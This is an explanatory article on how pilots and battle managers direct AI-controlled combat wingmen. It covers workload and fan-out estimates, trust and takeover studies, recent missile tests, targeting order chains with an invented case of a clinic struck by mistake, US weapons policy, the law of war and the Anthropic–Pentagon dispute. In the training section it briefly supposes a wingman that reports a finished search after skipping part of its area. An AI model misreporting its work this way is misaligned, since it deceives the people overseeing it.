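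The display also has to tell the pilot when a wingman can't comply. In Miller's scheme, a machine that cannot carry out an order must report this, and in flight it should keep checking whether headwinds, a fault or enemy action have made the order impossible. If a wingman has fuel for only three of its five passes, the alert "Unable" would be accurate, but "Fuel for three passes. Searching north half first unless changed within 20 seconds" would be more useful. If the default is sensible, a pilot who is dodging a missile can safely ignore the message.

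Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that an automated system cannot save people any work if they have to know everything it is doing and why. He proposes using the order to decide what the machine should communicate. A wingman with a search task could then leave out its turns and report only what it finds, any departure from the task and any limit it is about to reach.

### How many wingmen one pilot can direct

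Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, devised a simple estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct at once. In Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

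fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose a wingman can safely go 45 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 15 seconds. The fan-out is (45 + 15) / 15 = 4. Each wingman takes a quarter of a person's time, so a person with nothing else to do can direct four.

A pilot also has to fly the fighter. If that leaves 40 percent of the pilot's attention free, the pilot can direct 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 wingmen, which in practice means one. All these numbers are assumptions, not measurements from a real aircraft, but they show what a designer would have to improve. The pilot could direct two wingmen if interactions took 11.25 seconds instead of 15, or if the neglect time rose to 60 seconds. In the early 2000s, DARPA wanted one person to control at least five uncrewed combat aircraft in a simulation. To direct five wingmen with 40 percent of their attention free and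 15-second interactions, a pilot would need each wingman to operate alone for almost three minutes at a time.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a user can ignore a slower robot for longer, but the robot also takes longer to arrive. A wingman that circled far from the valley could go without attention for an hour and find nothing. More capable machines can also need longer instructions. If a more capable wingman could work alone for 90 seconds but each order took 45, the fan-out would fall from 4 to 3.

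The formula also leaves out several things that would lower a real pilot's limit. One is that wingmen may need attention at the same time. If four wingmen each need it a quarter of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 26 percent of the time. If all four send an alert together, the last one waits 45 seconds while the pilot deals with the others. At 200 meters per second, it flies 9 kilometers in that time. Simultaneous alerts are more likely in combat than they would be at random, because a single missile battery switching on can threaten all four aircraft.

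Interaction time also grows with the number of aircraft. Olsen and Goodrich divide the work into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that as an order. They think understanding the situation after switching from another robot probably limits fan-out the most. If each additional wingman adds 3 seconds to every interaction, an interaction with four wingmen takes 24 seconds and the fan-out is about 2.9. Even a full-time operator then can't keep up with four wingmen, but could just about manage three.

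Software can choose which wingman the pilot should look at next, but it may choose badly. In one of Olsen and Goodrich's examples, the software ranks robots by lack of progress and keeps sending the user to one with a broken wheel, when the best response is to abandon that robot. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object that the usual fan-out formula assumes ideal, one-at-a-time switching and ignores false alarms. If a third of a wingman's alerts were false, the pilot would still have to check every alert to find out which ones.

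Researchers can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how and uses the result to calculate how much effort an interface demands. One method is to give people more robots than they can handle and count how many are working effectively at any moment. Another is to add robots until the team's performance stops improving. An air force could do the same with pilots in a simulator, but it would also need to score how well they flew their own aircraft, because a pilot could raise fan-out by neglecting the fighter.

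### What the flight tests covered

In November 2024, Lockheed Martin described a test in which a human "battle manager" in an L-39, a light jet, used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29 jets. The L-29s worked together against two mock enemy aircraft, with simulated sensors and weapons. According to The Aviationist's *Battle Manager-Pilot Commands AI-controlled Aircraft In Real Time During Skunk Works Test* (2024), this test was the third in a series and the first in which a person directed the AI in real time.

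The battle manager in this test gave fairly high-level orders, choosing targets and leaving the maneuvers to the wingmen, and directed two aircraft rather than one. But the L-39 has two seats, and a photograph TWZ published from a Skunk Works test shows the touchscreen in the back one, so someone else could fly the plane. A battle manager who doesn't have to fly has far more than 40 percent of their attention free, so the test is weak evidence of what a pilot alone in a fighter could do.

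The U.S. Air Force has chosen to start with the harder case, a pilot flying alone. It plans to use the single-seat F-22 as its first airborne controller for CCAs. The tests used General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger drone as a stand-in for a CCA.

| Test | Where the pilot was | What the pilot ordered |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 and MQ-20, October 2025 | In flight | A mock mission, no list of orders published |
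| F-22 and MQ-20, announced February 2026 | In flight | Maneuvers, new waypoints, a patrol, an attack on an airborne threat |
| F-35 and MQ-20, announced May 2026 | In a parked aircraft | Maneuvers, new waypoints, sharing of aircraft tracks |

The companies paid for the October 2025 test in Nevada. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) describes it mainly as a demonstration of radios and data links. The test showed that a tablet in the F-22 could send an order to the drone, which is necessary for everything else. In General Atomics' February 2026 announcement, *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026), the company's president praised the mission's "flawless execution." The orders ranged from waypoints to whole tasks such as a combat air patrol, so the pilot could choose how much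 to specify.

In the F-35 test, the jet stayed on the ground while its pilot sent commands by satellite to the airborne drone, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. This made the test easier in one respect, because a pilot in a parked jet can look at a tablet for as long as they like. The satellite link is still an advance, since it works beyond the horizon. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose when the test took place.

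None of these announcements gives a figure for the pilot's workload, such as how long the pilot looked at the tablet or how much the extra task affected the flying. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works nevertheless presents the October test as evidence of "simple and intuitive interfaces" for single-seat aircraft. Each MQ-20 test used only one drone, as did the later flight in which an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, so none of them could show what happens when two drones need attention at once.

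### A search game with one wingman

Workload is easier to measure in a simulator. The Rafale study described earlier measured it with fighter automation but no wingmen. For *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues had 60 people from a university play a computer game in which each person flew one aircraft and directed another. Together, the two aircraft had four minutes to identify targets on a map and the range of the enemy's weapons. Most participants played video games regularly, and they did not have to be pilots.

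Participants could let the second aircraft choose its own priorities, set its priorities themselves, or send it to particular points. Most preferred to set its priorities, and every group did so more than 70 percent of the time. This is roughly the level of a play with a few details filled in. How closely people controlled the aircraft made no significant difference to the score, and some sent it no commands in four rounds.

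Seven of the 60 participants, about 12 percent, sent so many waypoints that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, and some took heavy damage or failed the round. Participants directed only one wingman, in a two-dimensional game. Fighter pilots have far more training in dividing their attention, but their aircraft are much harder to fly and they have more to lose.

Bowers and colleagues also compared ways to prepare people. One group of 20 read a six-page description of the second aircraft's software, another had a practice round with it, and the third got only basic instructions. The average scores were almost identical, from 1,275 to 1,295 points. On a questionnaire after the last round, the people who had practiced reported more effort and frustration than the others. People may try to do more with a wingman they are familiar with.

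The game partly supports the makers' claims, since most people could direct another aircraft while controlling their own. But it also shows why an average or a single successful flight is weak evidence. A test with one good pilot would probably have missed the problem those seven people had. Parasuraman and Miller (2006) had already warned in *Delegation Interfaces* that automation can increase workload and reduce people's awareness of the situation. To decide how many wingmen to give each pilot, an air force would need to test many pilots with one, two and four wingmen, and publish the bad results along with the average.

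### Measuring trust in flight

Asking pilots whether they trust an autonomous wingman is of limited use, because people don't always behave as they say they will. Researchers therefore also look at what pilots do and how their bodies react.

Head-down time is how long the pilot looks at displays in the cockpit instead of outside. An eye tracker can record it. A pilot who keeps checking the wingman may not trust it, but may also have a confusing display. Very little checking could mean that the pilot is justifiably confident or has forgotten the wingman. It helps to measure how well the pilot does a second task at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich mention mental arithmetic as a test of spare attention, and in a cockpit the pilot's own mission could serve the same purpose.

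Heart rate and sweating are harder to fake, but they respond to danger, effort and hard turns as well as to distrust. A fair comparison would have the AI and a human fly the same turn, ideally without telling the pilot which one was flying.

DARPA worked on this problem in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), its program on AI in dogfights. In an early experiment, one pilot kept switching off his AI assistant before it could help him fly, because he was convinced that it would make mistakes and endanger the mission. *Teaming Up With AI* (Seck, 2023) reports that DARPA later attached sensors to pilots in trainer jets to record their heart rate and sweating. It describes the sensor experiment as still under way and gives no results. One pilot's reaction doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show how early takeovers can spoil a test, because pilots can't learn whether to trust an AI that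 never gets to act.

Takeovers are the easiest signal to count, but a Canadian study shows that they can be hard to interpret. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The aircraft was a small two-seat plane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself, usually with a pilot who could take control. Two test pilots and three engineers watched the recordings and rated how much they had trusted the system at each moment and how much trust they had needed to leave it alone. In the study's model, a person takes over when the trust needed exceeds the trust they have.

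During takeoff, the pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the autopilot. Landing required the most trust, because a mistake close to the ground would leave little time to recover. In cruise, the pilots relaxed, and their trust slowly grew as the system held its course more precisely than they could. They also sometimes took over while taxiing, where they saw hardly any danger, because the system accelerated and braked so gently that they became impatient. Counting every takeover as a sign of distrust would have been misleading.

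The pilots weren't entirely consistent either. In some tests, the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its response. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the software flew it, even though they knew the software had finer control.

The trust ratings are the weakest part of the study, because the participants made them after the flights from memory and video, and nobody had planned the flights as a trust experiment. Five of the seven authors worked for Ribbit, the company that developed the system. The hand on the switch is better evidence, because the cockpit camera recorded it at the time. The study also covered only the aircraft the pilot was sitting in. A pilot can feel their own aircraft start to drop, but has to notice a wingman's mistake on a screen or through the canopy.

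### Taking over too often and monitoring too little

Hayhurst and colleagues write that people who trust a machine too little don't use it, while those who trust it too much become complacent and monitor it poorly. They cite friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air-defense system as an example of too much trust. Operators were supposed to be in the loop, but they relied on the system so heavily that it was effectively autonomous. This is automation bias again, but a wingman keeps moving while nobody checks it.

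In the fan-out example, a distrustful pilot might check a wingman after 15 seconds instead of 45, which cuts the fan-out from 4 to 2. With 40 percent of the pilot's attention free, the pilot's calculated capacity is 0.8 aircraft. The pilot can't properly direct even one wingman and will start to neglect the fighter. A complacent pilot might leave the wingman alone for 90 seconds. The calculated capacity rises to 2.8 aircraft, but the wingman performs below an acceptable level for the last 45 seconds of every 105-second cycle, or 43 percent of the time.

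The main benefit of predictable behavior is fewer unnecessary takeovers. In the Canadian tests, any sudden downward movement of the nose just after takeoff raised the pilots' stress, even when it was safe. If a wingman shows its next turn on the display a few seconds in advance, the pilot has less reason to mistake the turn for a fault. The pilot only needs to know what the wingman is about to do. The wingman doesn't have to behave the same way every time, and doing so would also help the enemy.

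Experience with F-16s suggests that false alarms matter too. The Air Force began adding an automatic ground-avoidance system to the jets in 2014, but some pilots switched it off because of false alarms and needless pull-ups. The system then improved, and commanders required pilots to use it. By late 2023 it had saved 11 pilots, Seck reports. Both changes probably helped, but commanders would have had difficulty justifying the requirement if the false alarms had continued.

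Training can reduce both errors, depending on its content. In the search game, six people who had not practiced with the second aircraft were reluctant to let it set its own priorities because they didn't understand how it would do so. Those who had practiced used that setting more. Those who had read the six pages learned sooner to give it the dangerous work, which it was built to withstand, but they also controlled it more directly than the others. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining written information, structured practice and time to experiment.

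Practice with a wingman that works well may make pilots worse at monitoring it. If the wingman makes a serious mistake on one flight in 200, a pilot who has flown with it 20 times has a 90 percent chance of never having seen one, and has probably learned that checking is a waste of time. Instructors would have to add failures in the simulator, including some that are hard to notice, such as a wingman that reports a finished search after skipping part of the area. They would also need to include many ordinary flights, because pilots would learn to take over at the first odd turn if the simulated wingman failed every other time.

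## How orders and the authority to fire reach the wingman

An instructor can teach a pilot to notice when a wingman skips part of its search area, but it is much harder to teach the pilot to notice that the wingman is looking for the wrong thing. That mistake usually began hours earlier in a headquarters, and if the wingman carries out the bad order perfectly, nothing in its behavior will show the pilot that the order was wrong.

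### What each handover leaves out

Suppose planners in the air operations center accept a software recommendation to have an armed wingman find and destroy the radar in the valley. The table shows a typical path for that order, though it varies with the mission and with what the commander has delegated.

| Handover | What is passed on | What tends to drop out | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software to planner | A ranked pairing of target, aircraft and weapon | Discarded options, and source reports that the software doesn't link to | The planner, or the commander who approves the plan |
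| Headquarters to battle manager and flying unit | A line in the air tasking order with the target, position, time and weapon | When anyone last saw the target, and how sure they were | The unit, if it can't fly the mission; the battle manager, who can hold or divert it |
| Battle manager to pilot | A short message with changes and permissions | The reasons for the changes | The pilot |
| Pilot to wingman | A structured message with the task, area, limits and type of target | Anything the message has no field for | The wingman's software, but only over limits that someone has defined |

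Each cut is sensible by itself, since a pilot in flight can't read an intelligence file. But the people who design these messages choose the fields that the next person needs to carry out the order, and those fields don't always include what that person would need to doubt it. The order has a field for the radar's position and probably none for an analyst's remark that the site has looked quiet lately.

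The task also gets harder to refuse as it passes down the chain. A planner can reject the pairing on a hunch. The battle manager and the pilot can too, but by then a tanker and a jamming aircraft are in the air to support the attack, and turning back wastes their work. The wingman's software will reject a task if fuel is too low or the route crosses the avoidance zone. It will reject one because the location doesn't look like a radar site only if its designers gave it a test for that.

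Weapon release authority, the right to order or approve the firing of a weapon, is assigned separately from the task. The air component commander, the battle manager or the pilot may hold it, and it can pass from one to another during the mission while the task stays the same. Air Force battle managers cannot order space or cyber attacks and only prepare those options for commanders, said Colonel Ohlund, who directs the DASH experiments (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). A plan that combines the wingman with a cyberattack on the radar therefore needs a second approval from someone else. If the software writes the plan in ten seconds but the second approval takes 20 minutes, an airborne wingman flies 240 kilometers in circles while it waits.

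### A clinic on the target list

The following case is invented. Six days before the attack, a drone photographs the radar truck beside a farm. The radar crew drives away that night. Two days later an aid group parks a mobile clinic in the same spot, with a generator and a satellite dish on the roof. The day before the attack, a clerk corrects the spelling of the farm's name, and the database stamps the record with that day's date.

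1. The targeting reviewer checks that the record is complete and recent. It carries yesterday's date.
2. The planner checks that the weapon suits a radar truck and that the aircraft has enough fuel.
3. The commander checks that destroying the radar serves the objective and that the expected civilian harm is acceptable. The estimate is close to zero, because it assumes that everyone at the site belongs to the radar crew.
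4. The battle manager checks that the flight is on time and that no friendly troops are nearby.
5. The pilot checks the coordinates and sends the wingman to look for a truck with a dish and a generator.

The wingman finds a truck with a dish and a generator and reports a match. The pilot approves the shot.

All five people did their own step correctly. If each had also asked whether the radar was still there, with an independent one-in-two chance of catching the error, it would have survived only one time in 32. Instead, each assumed that somebody else had asked, so the error was certain to survive. The outdated label on the school in Minab appears to have lasted in much the same way.

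The wingman's report is the most misleading part, because it looks like independent confirmation. Suppose its software reports a match for 90 percent of real radar trucks and for 20 percent of other trucks with a dish. A pilot who thinks the record is fresh might be 95 percent sure that the truck is the radar, and the match raises that to about 99 percent. But if nobody has seen the mobile radar for six days, 30 percent might be a fairer starting point, and the same match raises that to only about 66 percent.

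The date of the last sighting is short enough to include in any message, and it would have changed the pilot's decision more than a better camera on the wingman. A headquarters could also make one named person responsible for confirming that each target still matches its record, with the right to stop the attack. This takes time and staff, and a commander in a hurry can overrule that person.

### Battle managers who command wingmen

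Orders take a shorter path if the battle manager sends them directly to the wingman instead of through a pilot. Boeing (2025) announced that in a June 2025 trial in Australia, one operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft controlled two MQ-28 Ghost Bats in flight and a simulated third in a mission against an airborne target. The battle manager in Lockheed Martin's L-39 test had a similar job in a much smaller aircraft.

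This arrangement has advantages. An E-7A operator doesn't have to fly, can see much more of the sky than a fighter pilot, and can ask colleagues in the same cabin. Australia's defense industry minister, Pat Conroy, wants at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, which means at least 12 wingmen for a flight of four fighters. If each full-time operator can direct four wingmen, as in the earlier example, three operators could direct 12. The four pilots, with 40 percent of their attention free, could properly direct about one each.

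The two levels of command merge here, because the person who decides which aircraft should attack also gives the wingman the order. This eliminates a message that could be garbled, but it also leaves out the pilot, who might have looked at the clinic and hesitated. It also concentrates the risk, because if the enemy jams or shoots down the E-7A, every wingman it was directing loses its commander at once.

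Wingmen may also change commanders in flight. The American services want to be able to pass control of their wingmen back and forth, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Exactly one person should hold the authority to fire at any moment, which is hard to guarantee over a bad link. Suppose the battle manager sends "yours", the pilot answers "mine", and jamming blocks the answer. The pilot believes the handover is complete, but the battle manager doesn't know whether it is. One solution is to have the wingman record who has control and accept weapon orders only from the last person whose takeover it has acknowledged. A commander whose display doesn't show that acknowledgment must assume that somebody else has control.

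### Software that hands out the tasks

The Pentagon is also paying for software through which one operator would command a group of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) challenge on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds for up to $100 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The general who then led the warfare group wanted commanders to state the effects they want, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, without menus or programming.

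The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the program had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes an official saying the software reduces operators' workload. There are no figures yet, but the department plans to publish results when the competition ends.

In the challenge, OpenAI's model would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the drones or choose targets, according to two unnamed sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). Several defense officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. But the challenge's later phases include finding targets and engaging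 them.

How the software translates an order can still determine who gets shot at. "Cover the north road" can mean watching the road, or firing at whatever threatens friendly troops on it. If the commander meant the first and the software applies the second, a reconnaissance task becomes permission to attack. The software should show the operator its version of the order, such as "observe, no weapons, until 14:00", and wait for confirmation. But an operator with 12 drones and a new order every minute may start confirming without reading.

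The "orchestrator" in the MASH experiment is a separate project that connects planning programs to each other. If an air force linked both kinds of software, the planning aid would carry out its plans as well as propose them. A planner in the air operations center could accept a plan and send tasks to a dozen wingmen with the same click. This would prevent mistyped coordinates, but the battle manager and the pilot would see the order only after the wingmen had received it.

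Ohlund uses "on the loop" differently from Palmer, which makes such a system harder to discuss. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he says that a person on the loop receives recommendations that a computer has sorted and prioritized, then makes the final decisions. Under Palmer's definition, the machine acts unless the person stops it. If the operator of a missile-armed wingman stopped responding, the wingman would hold fire under Ohlund's definition and shoot under Palmer's. A requirement for such a system should state what the wingman does when the operator doesn't respond.

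### Four missile firings

From November 2025 to November 2026, four types of uncrewed jet fired air-to-air missiles in tests.

| Date | Aircraft | Target and result | Source of the target data | Who authorized the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2025 | Kizilelma (Turkey) | Jet-powered drone, hit | Its own radar | Not stated |
| 8 December 2025 | MQ-28 (Australia) | Jet-powered drone, destroyed | An F/A-18F fighter, which shared its track | An operator aboard an E-7A |
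| July 2026 | YFQ-44A (United States) | Digital target | A track fed to the aircraft's software | A human operator, reportedly on the ground |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A (United States) | Digital target | Not stated | Not stated |

The Australian test is the best documented. The three aircraft took off from separate places, and an E-7A operator took charge of the MQ-28 in the air. According to Boeing's December announcement (2025), the fighter identified and tracked the target, all three aircraft received the data, and the MQ-28 moved into position and waited for authorization from the E-7A. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms that the MQ-28 destroyed the target while serving as the E-7A's wingman. The wingman is usually envisioned as being commanded by the pilot of the fighter beside it.

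Neither Boeing nor the Australian military has said whether the MQ-28 could have found the target without help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. Because the track was shared, three displays could also show the same mistake. The E-7A has a powerful radar that its operator could have used to check the fighter's track, but whether the operator did so isn't public.

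The Kizilelma did more of the work itself. It took off in formation with five F-16s and aimed with its own radar, according to European Security & Defence (2025). Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* identifies the aircraft as the fifth prototype. The manufacturer, Baykar, claims in *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) that this was the first time an uncrewed fighter hit a jet-powered target beyond visual range. Boeing's claim to a first nine days later is narrower, since it covers autonomous aircraft that use the American AIM-120 missile. Both claims can be true, and neither depends on how the shot was authorized.

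The two CCA firings tested less of an engagement because they used digital targets, which exist only in software, so the missile had nothing to hit. Such a test can show that the order reaches the aircraft and that the missile leaves it safely, but not that the aircraft can tell an enemy from an airliner. An Anduril vice president said in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026) that in July the software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

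New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that that operator was on the ground, and that the aircraft located the target and fired a live missile. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) cites an Air Force spokesperson who said the missile was inert. The target was digital, so there was no physical aircraft for the YFQ-44A to locate. The spokesperson and Anduril are better sources on these points, but the New Atlas article is the only account of where the operator sat.

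In November the YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) doesn't identify who gave the order, but under the Air Force's stated policy it should have been a human operator.

Emerald Flag, the exercise in Florida in December 2026, should be a better test of the whole path. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit said in September that it would be the first live demonstration of the complete chain with CCAs, in an attack with several kinds of crewed fighter. He wanted to learn whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" work, and he also hoped pilots would come to trust the aircraft. Trevithick and Altman reported on 3 December that two CCAs of each type had flown from Nevada to Florida. There were no results yet, and the Air Force told reporters to expect only "limited details",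 according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

### Approving one shot or a whole engagement

The Air Force's July announcement, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. It also includes General Dale White's statement that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters", which is harder to reconcile with the first statement than it looks.

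They are compatible if the operator approves a shot at one particular aircraft and the software then picks the best moment to release the missile. They are also compatible, in a looser sense, if the pilot sets the parameters in advance, for example by permitting the wingman to fire at any aircraft that enters a certain block of sky before 14:30 and fails to identify itself as friendly. A human makes a decision in both cases, but in the second the human approves a description of a target and the software decides which aircraft fits it.

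When the pilot gives that permission, the aircraft the wingman will eventually shoot at may be more than 100 kilometers away or still on the runway.

Suppose a friendly or civilian aircraft strays into the block during one in ten such permissions, and the software mistakes 2 percent of these aircraft for enemies. That is one wrong shot per 500 permissions, or one every ten days in a war with 50 permissions a day. If a person had to approve each shot and caught 80 percent of the mistakes, the rate would fall to one every 50 days. Human approval would also be slower and require a working link, so the wingman would lose some fights it could have won. An air force could reasonably accept advance approval over an empty sea in a major war and reject it near an airport.

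The July and November tests don't show which kind of approval the Air Force intends to use in combat. DVIDS's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026), a statement about the aircraft's part in a Pacific exercise, promises a human in the loop "for all critical decisions" but doesn't define "critical".

### The Pentagon's rule for weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Air Force repeats in its doctrine. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

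It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them, with exceptions such as the defense of bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to respond to. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, but those on uncrewed aircraft must not select new targets when the link fails.

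A CCA that fires only at tracks an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. One with permission to shoot at anything hostile in a block of sky looks autonomous, unless those targets count as a specific group that the pilot selected, which is open to legal dispute. The same aircraft could fall into either category depending on how its pilot words the order. This makes the rule awkward to apply, because officials have to classify the aircraft years before the flight.

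Decision aids appear to have no equivalent rule. They are subject to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, ordinary software testing and the rules on targeting, but none of these requires the directive's two rounds of senior approval. An image detector that picks out launchers for a wingman's missile is part of a weapon system, but the same detector probably isn't when it picks out the same launchers for a planner at headquarters.

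### The law of war

The law of war places its duties on people, so it doesn't draw this line. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

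In the invented case, the duty applies to the reviewer, the planner and the commander as much as to the pilot. Opening the record to check the photograph's date would have taken about a minute, so it was clearly feasible. The pilot's position is different, because the pilot never received the date and had a matching report from the wingman. It would be hard to show that any one person acted unlawfully, since each could point to checks they had reason to think others had done. The law covers the adviser's output in principle, but it is much easier to apply when one person had all the relevant facts.

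The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, treats the two kinds of machine differently. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it called for new binding rules that would ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. A wingman with standing permission to fire over a busy valley would have trouble meeting those limits.

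The ICRC hasn't asked for a comparable ban on decision aids. It says that they should support human judgment and not replace it, that people must make the legal assessments, and that speed and automation bias can make this impossible in practice. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves armed forces to decide whether their own staffs still exercise any judgment.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, but they had not agreed on any binding rules when the 2026 talks began. The expert group was supposed to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The group's working draft covered systems that identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Planning software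 such as Maven doesn't engage targets, so it would have remained under existing law even if every government had agreed to the draft.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strictest limits on military AI under dispute in early 2026 were in a supplier's contract. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude, which ran inside Maven, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

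Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. He didn't rule out such weapons in the future. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data, much of which the government can buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law hasn't caught up.

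The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either thing, and that laws and policies already set the limits. It objected to a private company having a say in military operations. The objection has some merit, because elected governments, not suppliers, are accountable for the use of force, and a commander can't call a company in the middle of a battle to ask what its terms permit. But if the Pentagon didn't want these uses, it would have given up little by accepting the two exceptions. Anthropic could answer that policies, including Directive 3000.09, change more easily than contracts.

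On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, which kept the company out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has meanwhile pressed for other leading models on its classified networks without the usual restrictions.

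Neither of Anthropic's conditions applied to decision support, which the company was willing to keep supplying. If the Pentagon had accepted both conditions, Maven could still have proposed targets to a hurried staff as before.

### Whether weapon rules miss the decision

Critics can therefore argue that governments regulate the wrong machine, because the rules concentrate on the moment of firing, when the important choices may already have been made. The clinic case supports this argument. The wingman would comply with Directive 3000.09 because an operator selected the target and approved the shot, but the directive gives no one a reason to open the record and find the real date of the photograph.

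The usual argument against requiring senior review of AI decision aids is that a person still has to decide before a weapon is used. That decision is a real check, because a planner can refuse, a commander can face a court-martial, and a proposal does no harm unless someone adopts it. Decision aids are also hard to define without including spreadsheets and maps, and a senior review of every one would stop the Air Force from fixing a tool in two weeks, as it does in the DASH sprints.

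But the reply shows only that somebody is responsible, not that anybody is likely to notice the error. That depends on the share of errors that people catch, which the Air Force hasn't published for any of its planning tools. If a human's approval at an earlier stage is enough, then a wingman with a standing permission is also acceptable, because a pilot approved the permission. Defenders of the distinction would answer that the planner approves a particular target, while the pilot approves only a description. That is true when the record is right, but the staff who approved the "radar" beside the farm had also approved a description, and it no longer matched what was there.

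The critics' case supports a modest rule on any software that nominates targets more than it supports relaxing the rules on wingmen, which prevent a different kind of mistake. Such a rule could require the date of the last real observation to stay with the target's record until it reaches the person who approves the shot. It could also require a log of every person or program that changed the target's priority, and tests with planted errors before a headquarters relies on the tool. The date and the log would take little effort, but the tests would take weeks of experienced people's time and might have to be repeated for a new version of the software.
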